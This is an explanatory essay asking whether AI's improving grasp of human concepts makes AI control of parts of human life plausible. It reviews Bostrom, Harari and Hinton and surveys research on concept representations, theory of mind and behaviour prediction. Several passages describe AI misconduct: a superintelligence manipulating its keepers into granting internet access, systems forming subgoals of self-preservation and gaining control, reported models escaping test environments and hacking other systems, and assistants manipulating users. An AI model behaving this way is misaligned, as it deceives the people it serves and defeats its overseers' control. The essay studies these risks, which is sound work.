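# Does AI's growing grasp of human concepts make it plausible that AI could control parts of human life?

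## What does the claim say, and what would count as control?

A large language model is a computer system that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT runs on models of this kind. People wrote most of the text, so a model that predicts it well has to handle human concepts well. Concepts are the categories and ideas that people use to sort and reason about the world, such as "dog", "debt" and "promise". Some writers warn that a system that handles these concepts well has the means to influence people and could in time control parts of their lives.

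The argument mostly circulates as a warning, and warnings skip steps. Set out in full, it has five:

1. AI systems' grasp of human concepts is improving.
2. A better grasp lets a system predict how people will respond.
3. Prediction gives influence, because a system that can foresee responses can pick the words or actions that produce a particular one.
4. Influence can grow into control of some part of life.
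5. Someone or something will use it that way.

In step 5, the "someone" would be an operator, meaning the company, campaign or state that deploys an AI system and sets its instructions. The "something" would be the system itself, if it came to have aims of its own.

In step 1, grasping a concept means being able to define it, apply it and reason with it as people do. People disagree about whether this amounts to conscious understanding. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies modern neural networks, says in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) that "these things do understand". Robinson, in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a book review, calls an AI's apparent understanding "just a simulation of thought". The argument doesn't depend on who is right. If a model writes a message about shame that gets a man to pay a bill he doesn't owe, he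 loses the money whether or not the model consciously understands shame.

Researchers can examine a model's representations as well as its answers. A representation is a pattern of numbers inside the model that stands for a thing or an idea. If researchers find a stable representation of debt, for example, they have stronger evidence that the model grasps the concept than good answers alone could give them.

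### From influence to control

Influence is a broad term for any change that an AI system causes in what a person believes, wants or does, so even a weather app has influence. Persuasion is influence by reasons or evidence that the person can inspect and reject, while manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Control means deciding outcomes in some part of a person's life in a way the person cannot readily notice, refuse or reverse.

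Suppose a woman installs a budgeting assistant. For the first few months it uses only persuasion. It suggests that she move £200 into savings on payday and shows her the sums, and she decides whether to do it. If it told her falsely that a savings offer closed at midnight, that would be manipulation, though she could still ignore it. In the spring she ticks a box that lets the assistant move the money itself unless she objects within a day. This is delegation, because an AI system now settles a decision that she used to make. She can see and undo every transfer, although after a while she stops looking. The arrangement has become control two years later, when her bank releases large sums only with the assistant's approval, her landlord wants its rating before he renews the lease, and nobody at either firm has the authority to overrule it.

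The arrangements around the assistant changed between the first stage and the last, but it did not need to understand her any better or become more persuasive. People could therefore lose influence gradually by handing over decisions, which is an alternative to the five-step route and needs separate evidence.

The definition includes the word "readily" because an appeal that takes eleven months is little use to someone whose lease ends before then. Control in this sense is not always bad or new, since a tax office has it. In the example, the bank arguably holds the control and exercises it through software, a point that comes up again with Harari's critics.

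Some writers, such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari, set a lower bar for control. According to InternetUA's *Харарі попередив про нову загрозу ШІ* (2026), he told an Oxford audience that if people identify with their thoughts and machines produce those thoughts, then machines control them. Under the definition above, this is influence, possibly on an enormous scale, but not control, as long as people can still question a thought and drop it. Harari would probably reply that people are bad at this; he asked the audience whether they knew where the next word in their heads came from. That is a fair point, but it also applies to thoughts that come from parents and newspapers, and few would say that newspapers control their readers.

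### Bostrom, Harari and Hinton

The idea is older than chatbots. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out systematically in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than humans in almost every field. His sixth chapter lists six abilities that would help such a machine take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which he says includes "social and psychological modeling" and rhetoric. A machine with this ability could recruit human helpers, talk its keepers into giving it internet access, or persuade a government to adopt a course of action.

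According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A chatbot that argues as well as the best living politician would fall far short. Findings about today's chatbots can therefore do little to confirm Bostrom's scenario. They can still bear on the smaller claim that AI could control parts of human life, since running someone's finances takes far less ability than running the world.

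Bostrom contributes mainly to step 4. He describes how a machine could turn influence over a few people into power over many, and suggests that a single pliable accomplice might be enough to start. He treats steps 2 and 3 as one ability, which makes the link between modelling people and influencing them part of a definition. He assumes step 1, but his version differs from the one at issue now because his machine could acquire social skill by improving itself, without needing to learn it from human writing.

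Bostrom also puts off step 5. The sixth chapter of *Superintelligence* covers what a machine could do if it wanted control, and the seventh covers why it would want it. Betz (2017) formally maps the book's reasoning in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* and treats the two as separate premises. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that cognitive abilities are largely independent of goals and do not determine them. If that is right, a system's skill at manipulation is no evidence either way about whether it will manipulate anyone.

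The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the reading group quotes, disputes the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asks what follows if the gap is more like the one between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have much bigger brains than mice but don't control how mice live.

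Harari moved the argument from future machines to existing ones. In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, a 2023 essay for *The Economist* that the Israeli site Ynetnews also ran, he writes that AI has "hacked the operating system of our civilization" by gaining the ability to generate and manipulate language. He reasons that money, law, religion and human rights exist because people tell and believe stories about them, so anything that masters language can influence them all.

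Harari names three ways AI could gain influence over people. The first is argument, in which a person wastes time trying to change a bot's declared opinion while the bot can hone its messages until they work. The second is intimacy. Harari finds no sign that AI has feelings, but thinks it is enough that people grow attached to it. His example is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who lost his job in 2022 after he publicly claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient. The third is convenience, since people may come to treat one AI adviser as an oracle and stop looking elsewhere for news or shopping advice. The most extreme outcome he describes is a "curtain of illusions" that people could not tear away or even notice, which comes close to control as defined above.

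Harari argues for steps 3 and 4. For step 1 he points to what the new tools can do, which was reasonable in 2023. He mostly takes step 2 for granted. *AI Devouring Human Culture* (Berkowitz, 2023) reproduces passages in which Harari imagines a nonhuman intelligence that exploits "the weaknesses, biases and addictions of the human mind" with superhuman efficiency. He offers chess as the precedent, but chess is a poor one because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise by playing itself millions of times overnight, while nobody has a comparable way to practise on people.

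On step 5, his position has shifted. In 2023 he had politicians and advertisers in mind as well as machines, but by July 2026 he emphasized the machines. He told Jiménez Barca (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari*, that a knife cannot decide whether to cut salad or kill someone, whereas AI is an agent that makes decisions. His main civilian example was finance. In the Czech version of the interview, Britské listy's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), he suggests that AI could be running the financial system in five or ten years, and adds that the rules do not allow it now. That is delegation, and it would depend far more on permission than on insight into human minds.

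In Dir.bg's *Ювал Ноа Харари*, which covers a speech by Harari at Davos, the linguist Emily Bender objects that this way of talking obscures the people and corporations who build and deploy the systems. She has a point about step 5, since "AI will take over the law" leaves out who would let it. But she shares part of the worry, because she sees a danger in people trusting answers that sound all-knowing but come with no context or accountability, and in those answers shaping what they believe and do.

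Hinton comes closest to the claim about concepts. According to Fortune (2024), he was alarmed by a chatbot that could explain why a joke he had made up was funny. For the CBS programme he gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a riddle: the rooms of a house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. The model said to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones, and warned that painting the yellow ones would waste resources. Hinton argues that predicting the next word really accurately requires understanding the sentence. This directly supports step 1, though the evidence consists of a joke and a riddle. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised such claims, replied in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* He thinks Hinton is wrong about some of the science but right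 about what is at stake.

Hinton then goes straight to step 3. He says AI systems will be good at convincing people because they will have learned from every novel and from "all the books by Machiavelli". In May 2023 he added that machines unable to pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers", according to TRT World's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but disagree on solutions*. This leaves out step 2, the ability to tell what will work on a particular person. A written account of manipulation helps only a reader who has that ability, and many people have read Machiavelli without becoming successful manipulators.

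For step 4 he relies on a comparison. Madata.gr's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού* reports his warning in a conference talk that future systems might manipulate people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. In the same talk, he supports step 5 by arguing that capable systems will quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control, since both help with nearly any other goal. In August 2026 he told Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, that smarter systems would have "more and more complex intentions". He also said that nobody really has a clue what AI will be like in ten years.

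### An early objection to Harari

The economist Pierre Lemieux replied to Harari's essay within days on Econlib, an economics site with a free-market outlook. His first main objection was that artificial minds are unlikely to catch up quickly with human minds, which developed together with human culture over a few hundred thousand years, especially when training GPT-4 may have cost $100 million and costs rise faster than intelligence does. His second was that Harari's remedy, safety checks by a state regulator, would give the technology to the body most likely to use it against disobedient citizens.

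The forecast about pace has held up poorly. Three years later, Egan reports, OpenAI and Anthropic were disclosing that their models had broken out of test environments and hacked into other systems. The objection about the state is stronger, but it supports the five-step argument more than it weakens it. If governments would use AI against their citizens, then they are a candidate for step 5, and Lemieux says as much. He keeps Harari's picture of two races, one to build something like intelligence and one to educate people well enough that neither robots nor "the tyrants who would use them" can swindle and dominate people. He thinks the future is bleak if the first race ends before the second.

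In a comment on the article, a reader called MarkW wrote that the world has never been short of political content and that "attention is scarce, not text". He asked how a bot would get anyone to listen. Another reader, Dylan, replied with the example of text-message scams, in which people chat to a victim for weeks or months before asking for money. The labour involved limits how many people scammers can target, and a chatbot that remembers everything the victim has said would remove that limit.

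MarkW's objection is good against a flood of propaganda bots, which have to compete for people's attention, but it doesn't apply to Harari's oracle. A person who asks an assistant every morning what to read and what to buy already gives it their attention.

### Plausible and probable

A claim is probable if it is more likely true than not. It is plausible, which is a weaker standard, if it is likely enough to plan for. How likely it must be depends on what is at stake. A precaution that would prevent a harm is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of the harm, *L* is the loss it would cause and *C* is the cost of the precaution. If the loss is large enough, even a small *p* justifies the precaution.

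Hinton argues this way in an interview with *The Guardian*, summarised by the Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika. He says that he is not predicting a particular event, and that someone who heard that a bus had a 10 per cent chance of crashing would not get on. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction rests on no science or research. Huang is right that nobody has derived the number, but the case for planning doesn't depend on it, and extinction is a far more extreme outcome than control over some part of life. The case does need reasons to think the risk is more than negligible, and those have to come from evidence about the steps. Hinton told Business Insider in 2023 that it was still possible "that the threat will not materialize".

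A chain of steps is also less secure than it feels. The chance that all five hold is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of each later step given the ones before it. Someone who puts each of these at 80 per cent should put the whole chain at about 33 per cent, and at 60 per cent each the total is about 8 per cent. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, but they show that a conclusion can be improbable even when every step is probable, though it may still be plausible. The calculation also covers only this route. Control through delegation alone would bypass steps 2 and 3, so if either step failed, control would be less likely but not impossible.

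Step 1 would look weak if models defined concepts correctly but misapplied them, or failed when a tester reworded the question. Step 2 would look weak if models could accurately describe what people in general do, but predicted what a given individual would do no better than a simple statistical rule based on age and past behaviour.

Step 3 would fail if models barely persuaded anyone in experiments. It would also fail if models did persuade people, but for some reason unrelated to predicting them, because the influence would be real but the argument's explanation of it would be wrong. Step 4 would be weaker if the effects faded within weeks, if people dropped an assistant once it served them badly, or if banks and courts kept a human with the power to overrule the AI.

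Step 5 is the hardest to weaken when applied to operators, because companies and campaigns already pay for influence over people. For the AI systems themselves, useful evidence against it would be training methods that reliably produce capable models with no tendency to steer their users, even when nobody is checking.

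## How well do current AI systems grasp human concepts?

Researchers test a model's grasp of concepts in three main ways. They compare its judgements of similarity with people's, compare its representations with activity in human brains, and give it new tasks that require using the concept. Models do well at judging which things are alike. They do worse, and much less predictably, at using a concept they have just defined correctly.

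### The odd-one-out test

People struggle to rate how similar a cat is to a dog on a scale of one to ten, and they use the scale differently from one another. Psychologists avoid the problem by showing people three items and asking which fits least. Someone who sees a cat, a dog and a hammer will usually pick the hammer.

The third item affects the answer because it changes which properties matter. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which describes an early stage of the data behind much of this research, gives an example. Tomato and milk go together as foods if the third item is a table, but if it is wine, milk and wine may go together instead. With enough triplets, researchers can see which properties of an object people attend to across many situations.

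A formula links the choices to similarity. Call the items i, j and k, and write s_ij for the similarity of i and j. The chance that someone picks k as the odd one out is:

exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk))

Here exp is the exponential function, which makes every number positive and magnifies the gaps between them. Suppose the similarity of cat and dog is 3, that of cat and hammer is 0.5 and that of dog and hammer is 0.7. The three exponentials are about 20.1, 1.6 and 2.0, so the chance of picking the hammer is 20.1 out of 23.7, or about 85%. The remaining chance, about 8% for the cat and 7% for the dog, allows for people who judge the similarities differently or weren't paying attention.

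Researchers can't observe the similarities, so they infer them from the choices. They give every object a score of zero or more on each of many dimensions. To model the similarity of two objects, they multiply the objects' scores on each dimension and add up the products. Suppose the cat, dog and hammer score 1.6, 1.65 and 0 on one dimension, and 0.5, 0.7 and 1 on another. The similarity of cat and dog is then 1.6 × 1.65 + 0.5 × 0.7, or about 3, while the hammer's similarity is 0.5 to the cat and 0.7 to the dog. A computer starts from random scores and adjusts them until the formula fits the recorded choices as well as it can, while a penalty pushes most scores to zero. Researchers then name each dimension after the objects that score highest on it, for example "animal-related" if these are all animals.

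In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave this test to two AI systems. OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 was given a short description of each object, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 was given photographs. The test used 1,854 everyday objects, which can form about 1.06 billion triplets. Each system judged the same 4.7 million triplets that 12,340 people had already judged online.

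Du and colleagues fitted scores to each system's choices and kept 66 dimensions, to match the 66 that earlier research had found in people. The equal numbers are therefore not evidence that the systems resemble people, but similar dimensions would be. For ChatGPT, 31 of the 66 had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. For Gemini, 42 did. That is a fairly low threshold, but people and both systems all had dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport, and nobody had told the systems to use them. The scores were also used to sort 1,112 objects into 18 categories. ChatGPT's scores put 83% of the objects in the right category and the human scores put 87%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

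Most of the mismatches involve appearance. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists human dimensions such as "food-related" and "tools or elongated" alongside "red", "white", "black" and "tubular". Du and colleagues found no counterpart for the last four in either system. People sometimes picked an item by its colour where ChatGPT relied on a property such as being protective. Part of the gap comes from the test, because ChatGPT was given general descriptions of each kind of object, which left out what the particular photograph showed. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini was given the photographs and still had no dimension for red. The systems also made some finer distinctions than people did, with separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks, or for livestock and wild animals.

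Both systems are now old, and Du and colleagues could observe only their choices, not their internal representations. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used models whose representations anyone can inspect. The models were given a description and had to supply the word it described. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" should both produce "moon". LLaMA3-70B, which Meta had trained only to predict text, gave the exact word 79.5% of the time after one worked example and 89.5% after 24. The results held up with different descriptions of the same concept, which removes one possible weakness in step 1 of the argument.

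To check whether the model was simply copying, the researchers also showed it the test description with a false label, such as a random string of letters, and then asked for the word. With no other examples, the model repeated the false label. As the researchers added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly ignored the false label and gave the real word. The model was using what it had read about other concepts to work out what kind of answer to give, which a lookup table wouldn't do.

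Xu and colleagues then used the representation the model had formed at that moment to predict what people would say. On odd-one-out triplets, it predicted the human choice 52.4% of the time. Guessing would score 33%, and the ceiling is about 68% because people disagree with each other, so the model got a little over halfway from chance to the ceiling. FastText, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored 43.5%. The model did better on ratings. People had rated things on 52 scales, such as animals by speed or by size, and the median correlation between the model's predictions and the human ratings was 0.82. It did worst on rating clothes by age, and its odd-one-out errors were most common where people had chosen by colour or texture.

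Objects are an easy case, and understanding them is of little use for manipulating people. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser et al., 2025) used a wider range of words and a slightly different task, in which raters see an anchor word and choose which of two others is closer to it in meaning. With "cat" as the anchor and "rat" and "meow" as the options, most people choose "meow". In every model trained only to predict text, the representation of "cat" was closer to that of "rat".

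That example is an exception. Linhardt and colleagues tested 32 fairly small models on 2,539 triplets, each judged by at least 17 people. The average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time, and the best models matched that figure. One of them had only 450 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. The comparison slightly overstates the models' performance, because it uses whichever internal layer did best for each model.

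A version of Llama with one billion parameters scored 80% when the researchers read its representations, but only 48%, no better than chance, when they asked it the question in words. Only the largest models in the study scored as well in words as they did through their representations. The small models arranged the concepts in a human-like way but couldn't use that arrangement to answer.

The models were also poor at identifying which triplets people disagree about. The correlation between how clearly a model's representations favoured one option and how strongly people agreed was below 0.4, and larger models were no better. The models had learned the majority view but not where people disagree with it, which matters for any attempt to predict individuals.

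### Comparison with the brain

Matching brain scans is in one respect a harder test for models than matching people's judgements. A sceptic can say that models match the judgements only because people's writing is full of them, but people don't write down what their visual cortex does when they look at a bird.

*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) used scans of 17 people that measured blood oxygen, an indirect sign of how active each part of the brain is. During the scans, they thought about 180 concepts, from concrete ones such as "table" to abstract ones such as "emotion". They saw each concept in a sentence, beside a picture and in the middle of a cloud of related words.

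For every small cube of brain tissue, the researchers had 180 responses to each of three formats (sentences, pictures and word clouds). They correlated the responses for each pair of formats and averaged the three correlations. A high average means that the tissue responds to "bird" in much the same way whatever the format. They then fed the same material to 15 models, used the models' representations to predict each person's brain activity, and checked the predictions on material they had held back.

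The models predicted activity more accurately in the parts of the brain that responded more consistently. Across 360 areas, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds. For pictures it was 0.17, because the models also predicted activity well in areas of the visual cortex that respond to the image and may not register the concept. In one region on the underside of the brain, the predictions improved with consistency but were unrelated to how strongly the tissue responded to language. Ryskina and colleagues take this as a sign that models may represent meaning as well as words.

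The participants saw the concept word in all three formats, even beside the picture, so some of the consistency could come from reading the same word. The consistency in the region with no link to language makes this explanation less likely, but that region lies next to an area that recognises written words.

Xu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with LLaMA3-70B and found that its representations could predict brain activity in people looking at pictures, especially in areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. Scores from human similarity judgements predicted activity better in the early visual areas, which fits the trouble models have with colour.

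These results are a poor measure of progress. Ryskina and colleagues saw no strong differences between individual models, including GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which can't sustain a sensible conversation. If GPT-2 matches the brain about as well as much newer models do, a good match is weak evidence of what a model can do with a concept.

### Concepts at work inside a model

Similarity scores and brain scans can show that a model contains a human-like arrangement of concepts, but not that the model relies on it. To show reliance, researchers have to measure how the representations affect the model's output, or interfere with them and see what changes.

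Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published research of this kind in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues borrow global workspace theory from neuroscience. The brain does most of its work, such as adjusting posture, automatically, and a person has no access to it. The theory proposes that many processes can draw on a small part of the brain's activity, which the person can also report and reason with.

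The researchers looked for something similar in a language model with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table from calculus that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the tool measures how an internal pattern affects the words the model later produces, averaged across many contexts. If a pattern makes the model more likely, on average, to say "debt" later on, the researchers treat it as the concept of debt, available for the model to use. They found a set of such patterns, which they call the J-space, in the model's middle layers.

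The most useful result for judging a model's grasp of concepts comes from an experiment in which researchers removed the J-space. *The Model's Inner Stage* (Goltsev, 2026) reports that the model could no longer reason flexibly but still produced fluent text. If that is right, the model uses concepts when it reasons, and they aren't just a pattern that researchers can find. It also means that fluent text is poor evidence that a model is using concepts, because the model can produce it without them.

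Anthropic was studying its own technology, so outside opinion matters. The company consulted two neuroscientists. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. These discussions were closer to reviewing a paper than to repeating the experiment.

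### Correct definitions, wrong applications

A teacher can use a few well-chosen questions to find out whether a student who can recite a definition can also use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that such questions work on people for a reason that may not apply to models.

People misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two examples will reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer them all correctly without understanding the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but misjudges whether some other example fits the concept. The name comes from the fake villages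 that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem. But when it had to fill in a line of one, its line didn't rhyme, and it recognised this when researchers asked. A person might fail at one of these tasks, but it's hard to imagine someone giving that combination of answers.

To see how common this is, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they misjudged whether an example fitted it about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. (The paper reports 0.55, which is double the error rate.) They also failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and 40% of the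 time when asked to edit one so that it did or didn't fit.

The researchers then looked for contradictions. They asked a model for an example of a concept, or for something that wasn't an example, then asked it in a separate conversation whether its answer was an example of that concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. Two models that work through a problem before answering, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so only about 2% of the time. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 still got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, which tied for the worst score.

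This is a problem for Hinton's joke and riddle examples. When a person can explain why a joke is funny, we can rightly conclude that they understand it. If Mancoridis and colleagues are right, we can't conclude the same about a model until it has also used the concept in other ways. Their result is close to one of the findings that would make step 1 look weak.

How weak these results are depends on how people would score on the same questions. Many people can define the sunk cost fallacy and still commit it, for example by sitting through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. For the psychology questions, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to find biases in posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting" and used behavioural scientists' opinions as the answer key. Many educated people would surely get some of those questions wrong. The researchers argue, with examples, that the models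 made mistakes no one who understood the concept would make, but that is a judgement and not a measured human score.

The tested models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and several generations have followed. The study is good evidence that a model can define a concept and fail to use it, but it doesn't reliably show how often a 2026 model does so.

One possible reason models misapply concepts, even if they arrange them much as people do, is that they don't always use that arrangement. Xu and colleagues point out that models write one piece of a word at a time and don't necessarily draw on these representations as they go. This is still a guess, but it would explain the small models that gave worse answers than their representations allowed, and it fits Goltsev's account of a model that could write fluently without its J-space. A good test would be to check whether the J-space contains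 the right concept when a model writes a line that doesn't rhyme.

Another possibility is that the arrangement leaves too much out. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), by Shani and colleagues, starts from the fact that concepts compress information. A person who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near the playground may remember only "big scary dog near kids". This saves effort and keeps what matters, but a system that compresses too much will lose distinctions it later needs. The paper compares how models and people make this trade-off, and notes that its measures don't capture everything about human concepts.

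Du and colleagues removed the less important dimensions for each object, one at a time, to find the fewest that could explain the choices almost as well as the full set. ChatGPT's choices needed between 3 and 8 dimensions per object, and people's needed between 7 and 13. People seem to keep more in mind about each object, including how it looks.

### Is this understanding?

Many people who deny that models understand anything do so because models have no body. They argue that a model has read about lemons but never tasted one, so its words connect only to other words. The evidence partly supports this. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The models captured the features that don't depend on the senses or movement, but missed those that do.

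The models may still have the concepts. People who have been blind from birth learn about colour largely by inference, and what they know about it differs from what sighted people know. Yet few would say that they have no grasp of "red", and they can use the word in its political sense too. One school of philosophy holds that a concept's meaning is its role in thinking and among other concepts. On that view, the similarity studies are evidence that models grasp some meaning, and the failures that Mancoridis and colleagues found are evidence that models have got some of the roles wrong.

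Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, thinks it is a mistake to say either that "models think like humans" or that "models have no understanding at all", because each view generalizes from something true to the whole system. He would ask which tasks a system can reliably do, and treat whether it is an agent with its own beliefs and wishes as a separate question. This is the right approach for the five-step argument, because step 1 is about competence and agency might come in at step 5.

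People are also bad judges of how well AI grasps concepts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) notes that Descartes thought the ability to use words sensibly in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought. For more than three centuries no machine could do this, so people had little use for the rule in judging machines. Machines can do it now, and people still follow the rule by habit. Freire and colleagues compare this to seeing a face in a cloud and call it "linguistic pareidolia". It may happen even when people know they are talking to a computer. People credited ELIZA, an early chatbot that relied on fairly superficial tricks, with understanding and empathy.

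### Does influence need more than this?

The evidence for step 1, that AI's grasp of concepts is improving, is uneven. In the reverse dictionary study, larger models generally did better and their concepts were arranged more alike. In the other studies, small or old models already had much of the conceptual structure, and size made little difference to it, though it did affect whether models could use that structure to answer questions. So recent progress may be more in using concepts than in acquiring them, and progress in using them is what matters for influence.

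Current models know roughly how most people relate ordinary concepts to one another. They are weaker on how things look and feel, and they sometimes fail to apply concepts they can explain. Writing a letter that begs for money requires only the first kind of knowledge. The writer needs to know that "winter", "widow" and "heating bill" belong together and how they affect a reader, but doesn't need sensory experience. It hardly matters if four letters in ten fail, because sending another costs almost nothing, whereas accounting requires far greater reliability. A patchy grasp of human concepts can therefore be enough to influence large numbers of people, and if readers assume that there is a mind behind the letter, the grasp may not have to be as good as it looks.

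A long relationship with one person is more demanding. Someone who talks to the same assistant every day has many chances to notice that it contradicts itself, or that it can explain what a promise is but doesn't recognize one she has made. A mistake like that could cause a scheme that depends on her trust to fail.

Control through delegation does not require a good grasp of concepts, though a poor grasp makes the control worse to live under. Suppose the budgeting assistant treats a gift from the woman's mother as income and lowers her rating, and her landlord refuses to renew the lease. The assistant has misapplied a concept it could no doubt define, but the decision stands because nobody at the firm can overrule it.

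The largest gap in the evidence is that the studies that found the most human-like structure hardly covered shame, loyalty and obligation. Manipulation depends much more on these concepts than on the difference between livestock and wild animals. The odd-one-out studies use things that can be photographed, which excludes debts and promises. Ryskina and colleagues included some abstract words, and Mancoridis and colleagues included biases, which models misapplied even when they could define them.

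## Can a system that grasps concepts predict what a particular person will do?

An insurer sends a customer a letter thanking her for eleven years of loyalty, hoping she will renew without comparing prices. A model that knows what loyalty means can write the letter. Step 2 of the argument also requires the model to predict whether this customer will feel appreciated and renew, or suspect she has overpaid for eleven years and leave.

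### Keeping track of beliefs

Her reaction depends partly on her beliefs, for instance about what other insurers charge. Psychologists call the ability to keep track of other people's beliefs, wishes and feelings "theory of mind". They often test children for it with a story about a boy called Maxi, who sees chocolate go into a blue cupboard and leaves the room. While he is out, someone moves the chocolate to a green one. Children who say that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard have understood that he can believe something they know to be false.

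The psychologist Michal Kosinski tested models on stories of this type. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes 40 that a research assistant wrote from scratch so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Yet *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that the weaker GPT-3.5 solved 93% of Kosinski's false-belief tasks, about the level of a nine-year-old. If the weaker model can do better, the scores probably depend a lot on how the test is built.

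Another researcher, Tomer Ullman, changed the stories slightly. In one standard version, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. Models also did worse on second-order tasks, which involve predicting what one person thinks another believes.

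Those results date from 2023 and 2024. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the best models now match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but simple changes to the format still cause them to make mistakes. They also don't always act on what they predict. A model might correctly predict that Maxi expects the chocolate to be in the blue cupboard and then, in a game against him, make a move that only makes sense if he knows it is in the green one.

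The same overview describes a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two small models and read their internal representations with probes, which are simple statistical tools. The probes could identify what the character believed separately from what was true, so the models' representations distinguished the two.

That ability is real, but it is little help in predicting what a particular person will do. Anyone in Maxi's position would look in the blue cupboard, so a model can answer without knowing anything else about him. But two insurance customers who know the same facts about prices can react to the same letter in opposite ways.

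### Centaur

To predict individuals, a model needs records of what particular people did. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Psych-101, the largest such collection at the time. It covers 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. In one experiment, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens and learn from the points they win or lose. The researchers wrote out each person's session as text and trained Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, to predict each choice from everything that came before it in the session.

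Centaur was tested on the 10% of participants held back for that purpose. It gives each option a probability, and its score is the average negative log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, with the sign reversed so that lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists use for particular tasks. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, against 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

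Centaur also handled tasks outside its training data. One experiment had the same structure as a task from the training data but replaced its spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur scored 0.51, and the specialised model scored 0.61. Centaur also did better than Llama on logical reasoning problems based on a law school admission test, although Binz and colleagues had deliberately excluded logical reasoning from the training data. Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who was not involved in the work, told The New York Times that it was "pretty impressive".

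Other cognitive scientists were scathing. Science (2025) reported complaints that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues at the University of Bristol and elsewhere argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that successful prediction doesn't amount to explanation, and that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) similarly argues that Centaur only reads a story about someone taking part in an experiment and guesses how the story continues. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that, on one well-known decision task, other language models that had only looked up information about how the task works could fit people's choices about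 as well as Centaur.

Most of this is about whether Centaur explains the human mind, so it does little to weaken step 2. The insurer can use a correct prediction that its customer will renew without having a theory of her, even if the system made the prediction by continuing a story.

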